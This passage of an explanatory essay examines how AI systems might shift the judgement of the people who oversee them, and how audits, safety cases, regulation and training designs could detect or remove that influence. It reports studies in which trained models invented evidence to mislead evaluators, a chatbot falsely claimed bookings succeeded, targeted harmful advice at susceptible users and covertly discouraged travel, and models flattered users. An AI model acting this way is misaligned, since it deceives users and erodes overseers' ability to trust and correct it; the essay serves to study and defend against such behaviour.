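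A laboratory's major decisions are too rare for this kind of audit. If a laboratory makes ten major decisions a year about releases and safety rules, split evenly between the two groups, detecting a shift of five percentage points would take about 314 years. Detecting a 20-point shift would still take about 20 years, and the laboratory would have changed greatly by then. A clean audit of the few decisions that matter most is therefore very weak evidence that there was no influence, because the audit would probably have come out clean even if the influence were substantial.

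Small decisions are much more common. If 40 safety reviewers each make ten routine choices a week, such as which failures to investigate first, they make 3,140 choices in about eight weeks. That would be enough to detect a five-point shift if every choice were independent, but choices by the same person tend to be similar. Suppose the correlation between a reviewer's choices is only 0.05, and the auditor gives half the reviewers neutral outputs and the other half outputs with a lean. The 40 reviewers' choices can then never provide more information than 800 independent choices (40 / 0.05), however many each reviewer makes.

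The auditor can largely avoid this problem by randomising each choice separately, so that every reviewer gets some neutral outputs and some with a lean. But a reviewer who reads a good argument for the average on Monday may still apply it on Tuesday, when the output is neutral. The choices made with neutral outputs then look too much like those made with leaning ones, and the audit understates the influence. This design needs the fewest reviewers, but it is also the most likely to miss retained influence, because retained influence is this kind of carry-over.

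An assistant's influence on small choices may also be a poor guide to its influence on large ones. A reviewer who accepts its suggestion about which of two failures to examine first may resist its advice on a release decision, where colleagues argue both sides. Still, small choices determine much of the evidence that reaches a release committee. An auditor who tests twenty kinds of choice at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm, so a single positive result is reason to test again before accusing anyone.

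### Designs that could work

In the simplest audit, overseers record their view before consulting the system, and the auditor counts how often they switch to its recommendation. This treats the first view as the decision they would have made alone. Some will switch because the system told them something true and important, and others because they are inconsistent. The auditor can allow for inconsistency by also counting how often people switch when the system agrees with their first view. But the audit still misses any influence the system had before the audit began. An overseer who has read the system's summaries for six months may write down a view they got from them, and the audit will count it as an independent judgement. People may also defend a view more firmly once they have written it down, in which case the system has more influence when they aren't recording their views.

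Randomising which option the system presents first is easy, and it stops either option from gaining an overall advantage by coming first. Using it as an audit assumes that the system's bias affects reviewers mainly through the order of the options. Suppose reviewers choosing between two metrics pick the average 75% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second. Order makes a difference of ten percentage points. But the experiment can't show whether reviewers pick the average 70% of the time overall because it is the better metric or because the system argues for it more skilfully in both positions. It also can't detect the effect of leaving an option out.

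Comparing teams that use different models can expose a difference in content as well as in order. The teams must be otherwise alike, which is unlikely if they chose their own models. A cautious team might pick a cautious model, and the auditor would attribute the team's caution to the model. Assigning models at random solves that problem, but few laboratories have enough teams. The comparison also works only if the models have different preferences. Adding teams that work without AI would reveal a preference that all the models share, though those teams may be slower and make more mistakes.

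Many organisations could easily track how often officials override the system's advice, since their software already records the recommendation and the decision, but the override rate is hard to interpret. A rate of 2% could mean that officials approve almost all the advice without checking it, or that the advice is right 98% of the time. A high rate can also mislead, because officials who know that someone is counting may change minor details to look independent.

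An auditor could make the rate more informative by inserting some advice that is plainly wrong and seeing who catches it. Airports test their screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. But this shows only whether officials catch errors, so it doesn't help with choices between two defensible options. For those choices, the auditor would have to randomise the recommendation, as the Anthropic trial did. Few directors would allow that in a live safety decision. They might allow it on past cases, or for choices where either option is acceptable, but people may take more or less care when they know the answer doesn't matter.

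### What developers check

Dassanayake and colleagues have proposed the most detailed plan for checking whether an AI system could manipulate the staff of the company that built it. They want companies to cover this threat in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a particular system in a particular setting does not create unacceptable risk. The company could use any of three arguments:

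- Inability means that the system could not manipulate staff successfully even if it tried. The company would test it on manipulation tasks after experts had done their best to bring out its abilities, or show that it lacks prerequisites such as long-term planning or an understanding of what other people think.
- Control means that the company would stop an attempt before it did serious harm. It would monitor conversations for signs of manipulation, limit how information passes between the system and employees, and train staff to resist.
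- Trustworthiness means that the system would not try, even if it could succeed. Dassanayake and colleagues consider current methods for showing this largely insufficient.

In July 2025 they thought that companies could rely on the argument that the models of the time were unable to mislead their overseers. That argument has become harder to make, since AI models have beaten champion debaters at changing people's minds. It may still hold for some models, because misleading a team of engineers for months is different from winning a ten-minute debate, but a company would now need direct evidence.

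The plan assumes a misaligned system, one that pursues goals contrary to those of its developers or users. An assistant that always mentions the average first because of an accident of training has no such goal, so it could pass every test in the safety case and still influence which models the company releases. The plan also aims to prevent manipulation rather than to find its effects afterwards, although Dassanayake and colleagues observe that a change in the values of people responsible for safety is harder to reverse than a software fault.

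Most tests that developers can run today measure a model's behaviour rather than its effect on anyone. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 test scenarios covering seven categories of risk, including influence operations and a model's manipulation of its successor. Some scenarios give a model the opportunity to build a coalition against oversight. A grader then checks the model's answer and its written reasoning against separate lists of warning signs.

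Across eleven models, the share of scenarios with signs of risky behaviour ranged from about 14% to 73%. Newer generations did much better, but Kumarage and colleagues caution that these models may be getting better at recognising tests. No person takes part in the scenarios, so the scores measure how often a model produced text that could manipulate someone, not how many people it would have manipulated.

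According to Gausen, the most common ways to evaluate influence are automated. Developers check whether a model refuses to manipulate people, or they have it talk to a simulated user. These tests are cheap enough to repeat with every new model. AISI regards randomised trials with real people as the gold standard, but these trials take more time and money.

Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's policy on persuasion is mainly about a company's own model influencing the staff who oversee it. OpenAI included persuasion among the dangerous capabilities it tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and removed it in April 2025. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework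 in September 2025, to cover models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings.

Outside reviewers can check a developer's reasoning, but they often lack the data to measure influence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report for METR, an independent evaluator. They worked only from the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. To find out whether a model had shifted its overseers' decisions, reviewers would need records of those decisions and something to compare them with.

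### What regulators check

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that overseers can remain aware of this tendency, understand the system's limits and override it. The Act does not require anyone to measure how much overseers rely on a system. Awareness alone may achieve little, since warnings did not protect people from a biased writing assistant. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit and policing, so it would probably not include an assistant that summarises safety tests inside an AI laboratory.

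The Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban probably wouldn't cover honest arguments for one of two defensible metrics. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering this kind of influence because it lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. But like the companies' own policies, it concentrates on what a model could do to people in general.

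In the United States, the immediate problem is knowing where officials have used AI. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system they use in an official action, recording its purpose, version, evaluation and monitoring. A significant update to a system could count as a change to the rule it applies, and the agency would then have to follow the procedure for changing a rule. Courts would defer more to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard.

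A dossier of this kind would have helped in the West Midlands case, where the chief constable did not know that his force had used Copilot. It would also let an auditor find every action that involved a particular version of a system, which is the first step in any comparison. But because each dossier is attached to an official action, Caputo's proposal would not record how an agency's tools had changed the way its staff think. If an official reads an assistant's summary in March and drafts a rule from memory in September, the agency might reasonably list no AI system for that rule.

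### After the system is gone

None of these policies or laws requires anyone to measure how a system affects decisions after it is removed. The safety case covers a system that a company is about to use, automated tests stop when the model stops answering, and the AI Act's rules on overseers apply to the use of a system. The follow-up surveys in persuasion experiments come closest to measuring this effect, but researchers ran them on their own initiative, with members of the public.

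Gausen describes an AISI study of attachment to AI, a month-long randomised trial in which 3,500 people talked to models that sought a relationship with them to different degrees. Participants wanted more of the AI's company even as they enjoyed it less, and the researchers found signs of distress at separation. This is evidence that losing a system can affect people, but it concerns their feelings, not their professional judgement. Requarth would most like to see a study that tracks scientists who use AI in their own field and looks for shifts they haven't noticed, but writes that nobody has run one.

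Developers retire models often enough to allow many such studies. But a company that moves all its staff to the successor on the same day leaves no group on the old model for comparison. It also gives everyone a new source of advice just when the old one's effects would have become measurable. If the successor has the same lean, the staff's choices will not change, and an auditor could easily conclude that the old model had never influenced them.

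## Can a system be built that gains nothing from changing its overseers' minds?

Developers can build an AI system that gains nothing from changing its overseers' minds, in the sense that doing so doesn't raise its score in training. However, the clearest designs work only for narrow tasks, and such a system can still change minds. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so if an answer scores well because it shifted the overseer's judgement, the system will tend to produce more answers like it, even if nobody intended this.

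### How approval comes to reward persuasion

Developers train most language models partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to score well on those predictions. The developers want good work, but they measure someone's opinion of the work, which the work itself can change. An output can therefore raise its score by two routes:

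- output → quality of the work → score
- output → overseer's beliefs → score

Suppose an assistant summarises safety tests and an overseer scores each summary from 0 to 10. The assistant has time to add one thing to an ordinary summary, either an investigation of the rare failures or an argument that only the average failure rate matters.

| What the assistant adds | True quality | Overseer's score |
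|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| An investigation of the rare failures | 8 | 7 |
| An argument that only the average matters | 6 | 8 |

The investigation makes the summary two points better, but the busy overseer notices only half of the improvement. The argument adds nothing of value but convinces the overseer that the missing detail was unimportant. Training on these scores would favour the argument. If the overseer noticed the whole improvement, both additions would score 8, so more careful checking would weaken the incentive to argue without reversing it.

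*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that scoring each answer separately prevents only some kinds of influence. A system cannot learn to change someone's mind over ten conversations if its training counts only the next one, but the argument in the table earns its reward at once. Looking only one step ahead can also hide the harms of influence. A recommender trained only on the next click will choose clickbait, whereas counting later clicks can teach it that clickbait loses users' trust.

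### What the 2024 experiments found

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small language models with RLHF and had people check their answers. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often and accepted more of the wrong ones.

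| Task | Source of the training score | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | A model of people's general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions about a passage | A model of people's judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Whether the program passed the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

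The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of approval, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the scores never received the passage, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. The researchers restored the text, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49% to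 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

They re-ran only one of the three set-ups in the table and did not repeat the tests with people. The missing text also may not explain everything. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the training score rose. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers argue that such cuts are common in practice, and that people with little time cannot check long documents either. Their experiment still shows that training a model on a score that cannot detect errors can produce answers that mislead people, but it is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does so.

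In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on ratings from users. Language models played the users, partly because experimenting on real people would have raised ethical problems. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that always failed, and users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users hoped for support.

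The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot then stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect than a false confirmation. For example, it asked users if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

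Simulated users can't show how often this happens with real people, but a commercial product has since had a related problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Overseers may be easier to target than the paid raters who supply most feedback. A model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But an assistant may have months of conversations with a safety reviewer who uses it every day, so it could learn tricks that work on that reviewer in particular. This matters only if the developer trains the assistant on that reviewer's feedback, and the developer could decide not to.

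### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a system whose training ignores every answer that anyone reads. They call it a counterfactual oracle, an oracle being an AI system that can only answer questions. For a small random share of questions, a computer hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer on its accuracy. They call this an erasure. The rest of the time, the system gets a score of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The score is

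Score = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the computer hides the answer and 0 otherwise, *F* is what actually happens and *o* is the forecast. *S* can be −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when the forecast is the expected value of *F*. An answer that earns points has no readers, so it cannot earn them by changing anyone's mind.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and publishing this raises the profit to 7.8 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6). An ordinary forecaster, scored in training on the profit after publication, would do best by predicting 10.5, because publishing that forecast makes the profit 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5).

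The design assumes that a computer can score the hidden answers reliably and that the answers cannot tamper with the scoring. It also requires that nobody ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* likewise warns that safety depends on interactions between oracles and on how a model internally represents the imagined situation. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* says that an erasure just means choosing a question for training. It objects to calling the design safe because other problems remain, such as real questions that differ from those in training.

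Training also needs many hidden answers. If the computer hides one answer in a hundred, the developer has to ask roughly 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only inside the system's planning model, so people can read every real answer. The forecasts would then depend on how accurate that model is.

The biggest limitation for overseers is that many of their questions have no outcome to check. A counterfactual oracle could forecast how many serious failures a new model will have in its first month, but it could not determine whether the average or the worst category is the better safety metric, because no later event settles that. The laboratory could ask how many incidents would follow if it adopted the average, but it could score the answer only by adopting the average whenever the computer hid the forecast.

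Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This prevents elaborate manipulation, but the oracle can still favour one of two metrics with a one-word answer.

### Leaving the overseer's beliefs out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a causal diagram to identify a system's incentives. The system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from the system's action, through that thing, to its score. They propose removing the part of the score that comes through anything "delicate", meaning something that is easy to manipulate on purpose and whose right value is hard to specify. A person's political beliefs are one example, and an overseer's standards could be another.

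The training score becomes the score an action would have earned if the delicate thing had developed as it would under some default action:

Training score = *U*(*a*, *Z* under the default action)

Here *a* is the action, *Z* is the overseer's beliefs and *U* is the ordinary score. If the default in the earlier example is a summary with no addition, the overseer still believes that rare failures matter, so the investigation scores 7 and the argument scores 6. Training would now favour the investigation.

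Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but someone is standing in the short path. An ordinary system learns to push the person into a river and take the short path. The modified score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so pushing them earns nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot does take the short path, because it can respond to a change it had no incentive to cause.

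Designers need to know how the overseer's beliefs would have developed under the default action. When a task has more than one step, experiments alone cannot show this, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to separate the beliefs that should not affect the score from those that should. For example, if a summary reports a real fault, the overseer should believe the fault exists and credit the summary for finding it. A designer would have to let that belief affect the score while removing the effect of the belief that only the average matters, even though a single paragraph could easily produce both.

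The method also assumes that the delicate thing is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. This assumption failed in a recommender system that Farquhar and colleagues simulated, where users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Removing the incentive to shape users' preferences did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and it slowed the drift in those preferences but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

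### Penalising changes of mind

A developer could also let the overseer's beliefs count towards the score but charge the system for changing them:

Training score = approval − λ × (predicted change in belief beyond what would have happened anyway)

The number λ sets how much an action's score falls for each point it shifts the overseer's standards. In the earlier example, suppose λ is 1 and the argument shifts the overseer's standards by 2 points. The argument's score falls from 8 to 6, while the investigation, which shifts no standards, still scores 7.

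Building such a system requires a model of how people change their minds. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and three colleagues trained such a model on records of users' behaviour. They then rewarded recommenders for keeping users' preferences close to those that would have developed naturally. In tests with simulated users, these recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept the users engaged.

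Overseers are a harder case. A video platform has records of millions of users, whereas a laboratory may have 40 safety reviewers. The laboratory might have to show its reviewers manipulative arguments to learn how they respond to them.

Errors in the model would also matter more than their average size suggests, because training selects for high scores. Suppose the model is usually right but predicts that one unusual argument will shift standards by 0.5 points when the true shift is 2. That argument keeps a score of 7.5, which is higher than the investigation's. Training would tend to favor the arguments whose influence the model underestimates most.

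A penalty on all change would also penalize accurate reports of problems. Suppose a summary that clearly reports a dangerous fault gets an approval score of 8 but loses 3 points for shifting the overseer's view of the model, leaving it with 5. A vague summary that gets a 6 and shifts nothing would score higher. The developer could exempt justified changes, but would then have to define which changes are justified, and the penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary.

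### Whose preferences should count?

Someone has to choose the standard for judging a system's work, and people's standards can change while they use the system. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant obeys the first request, it overrides what she wants now. But if training rewards it for her eventual satisfaction, it could earn that reward by soothing her health worries until she is happy with the fast food.

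Their second example shows why the choice matters. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but a system could make him love them. He rates the first one it shows him at −100 and each later one at +100. If his rating at each moment counts, the system's total is zero after two rounds and positive from the third round on.

| Preferences that count | What the highest-scoring system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist, if training counts three or more rounds |
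| Bob's at the end | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist, even if training counts only one round |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he already was one |
| All the preferences he could come to have | Nothing |

RLHF most resembles the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it. Using the original preferences can trap someone in a view they would have outgrown, or make them miserable, even though it sounds safer. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

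Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count and find a flaw in each. Their own proposal, one of the eight, permits an action only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This prevents harm by any of those standards, but it often rules out everything except inaction. They also note that the same ratings can describe both undesirable influence and influence that looks desirable, such as leading someone who hates exercise to love it.

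An overseer's preferences raise the same problem. Suppose a committee prefers the worst-category metric, then reads an assistant's summaries and comes to prefer the average. Judging the assistant by the committee's later view would reward it for the change, while judging it by the earlier view would treat any good argument for the average as a failure. The strict rule would still allow some useful work, such as reporting a real fault, which the committee would want to know about whichever metric it prefers. But it would forbid the assistant from recommending either metric.

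### An effect without an incentive

None of these designs prevents a system from influencing people by accident. The counterfactual oracle had no incentive to affect the company's profit, but its forecast still raised the profit from 6 to 7.8. Random recommendations changed preferences in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation. Anthropic's trial chose the agent's leans by coin flip and didn't give the agent a higher score for persuading an analyst. An assistant that always mentions the average first may have picked up the habit from its training documents, even if the diagram has no path from the overseer's beliefs to the assistant's score.

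Removing the incentive is still worthwhile. When persuasion raises the score, more training can make a system more persuasive, and the system can learn to adapt its approach to each person, as the simulated therapy chatbot did. Without that incentive, training doesn't reward the system for persuading people, but a lean may still be strong. Developers would therefore need to test for leans even in a system that gains nothing from influence.

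### Which influence is legitimate?

Removing all influence would make an adviser useless, since people ask for advice so that it can change their minds. Overseers therefore need a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Proposed tests are based on intent, deception, the person's own considered view, or the fairness of the process, and each gives a different answer about an honest assistant that favors one side.

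A test of intent checks whether the system changed someone's mind in order to achieve something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes part of this test precise. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through the outcome, to something it is trying to maximise. But such a path doesn't prove intent, and almost any system that learns from approval has one that runs through its overseers' beliefs.

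Reading a system's written reasoning may not reveal its intent. Williams and colleagues' chatbot nearly always justified its harmful advice by saying it was for the user's own good, and such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. A test of intent would also pass the assistant whose lean is accidental, however much that lean affects the committee.

A test of deception is easier to apply, because an auditor can compare statements with facts. It would catch the invented evidence in Wen and colleagues' experiment and the chatbot's false claim that it had booked a trip. It would probably miss the question about the weather in New York, which contains no false statement. Extending the test to misleading omissions would catch more, but auditors would again need a standard for a fair answer.

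Another test is whether people would endorse the change in their views if they were fully informed and had time to reflect. This fits the purpose of advice, since a good argument should survive reflection. Carroll and colleagues include it among their eight options, as a score based on one privileged set of preferences. But someone has to choose those preferences, because nobody can observe what a fully informed committee would want. Derek's case also shows that training a system to satisfy the chosen preferences does not guarantee that the person will end up holding them.

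A laboratory could try a simpler version by telling overseers which option the assistant favoured, giving them the best opposing case and asking if they still agree. That would reveal some shallow agreement. But the assistant's influence may also have changed the judgement they use to reconsider, as seems to have happened with the students who read about invented firefighters.

Procedural tests compare a system's influence with that of a process people already accept as fair, so they don't require a judgement about which view is right. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. The change between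 the two surveys shows how informed discussion moved opinion.

The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four such polls in the United States and assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals and the rest talked about travel. None of the models had instructions to persuade. Talking to a model about the proposals tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. The association was statistically significant for both general political questions (p = 0.02) and questions about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no sign of it.

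The match was only partial, because the deliberative polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the AI conversations left it about the same. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, though not reliably more than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which opponents in a discussion group are less likely to do.

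A procedural test can detect an accidental lean because it measures a system's effect on opinion, regardless of the cause. For the same reason, it can pass a manipulative system that happens to push opinion in the direction deliberation would have taken it. A system could also fail for a good reason, such as knowing an important fact that the poll's experts did not. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise investigating large differences individually rather than training models to match the polls. They acknowledge that the polls have their own biases, since someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing material.

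No deliberative poll covers the choice between safety metrics, but a laboratory could run something similar. Suppose half of its reviewers initially prefer the average. A panel of them reads a balanced briefing, hears an advocate for each metric and discusses the choice, and 45% then prefer the average. If 70% of a similar group prefer it after reading an assistant's summaries, the 25-point difference is a reason to examine those summaries. The panel's result would also give the laboratory a practical baseline for measuring retained influence. But with 20 reviewers in each group, a difference that large could be due to chance, so the laboratory would need to repeat the exercise or bring in outside reviewers.
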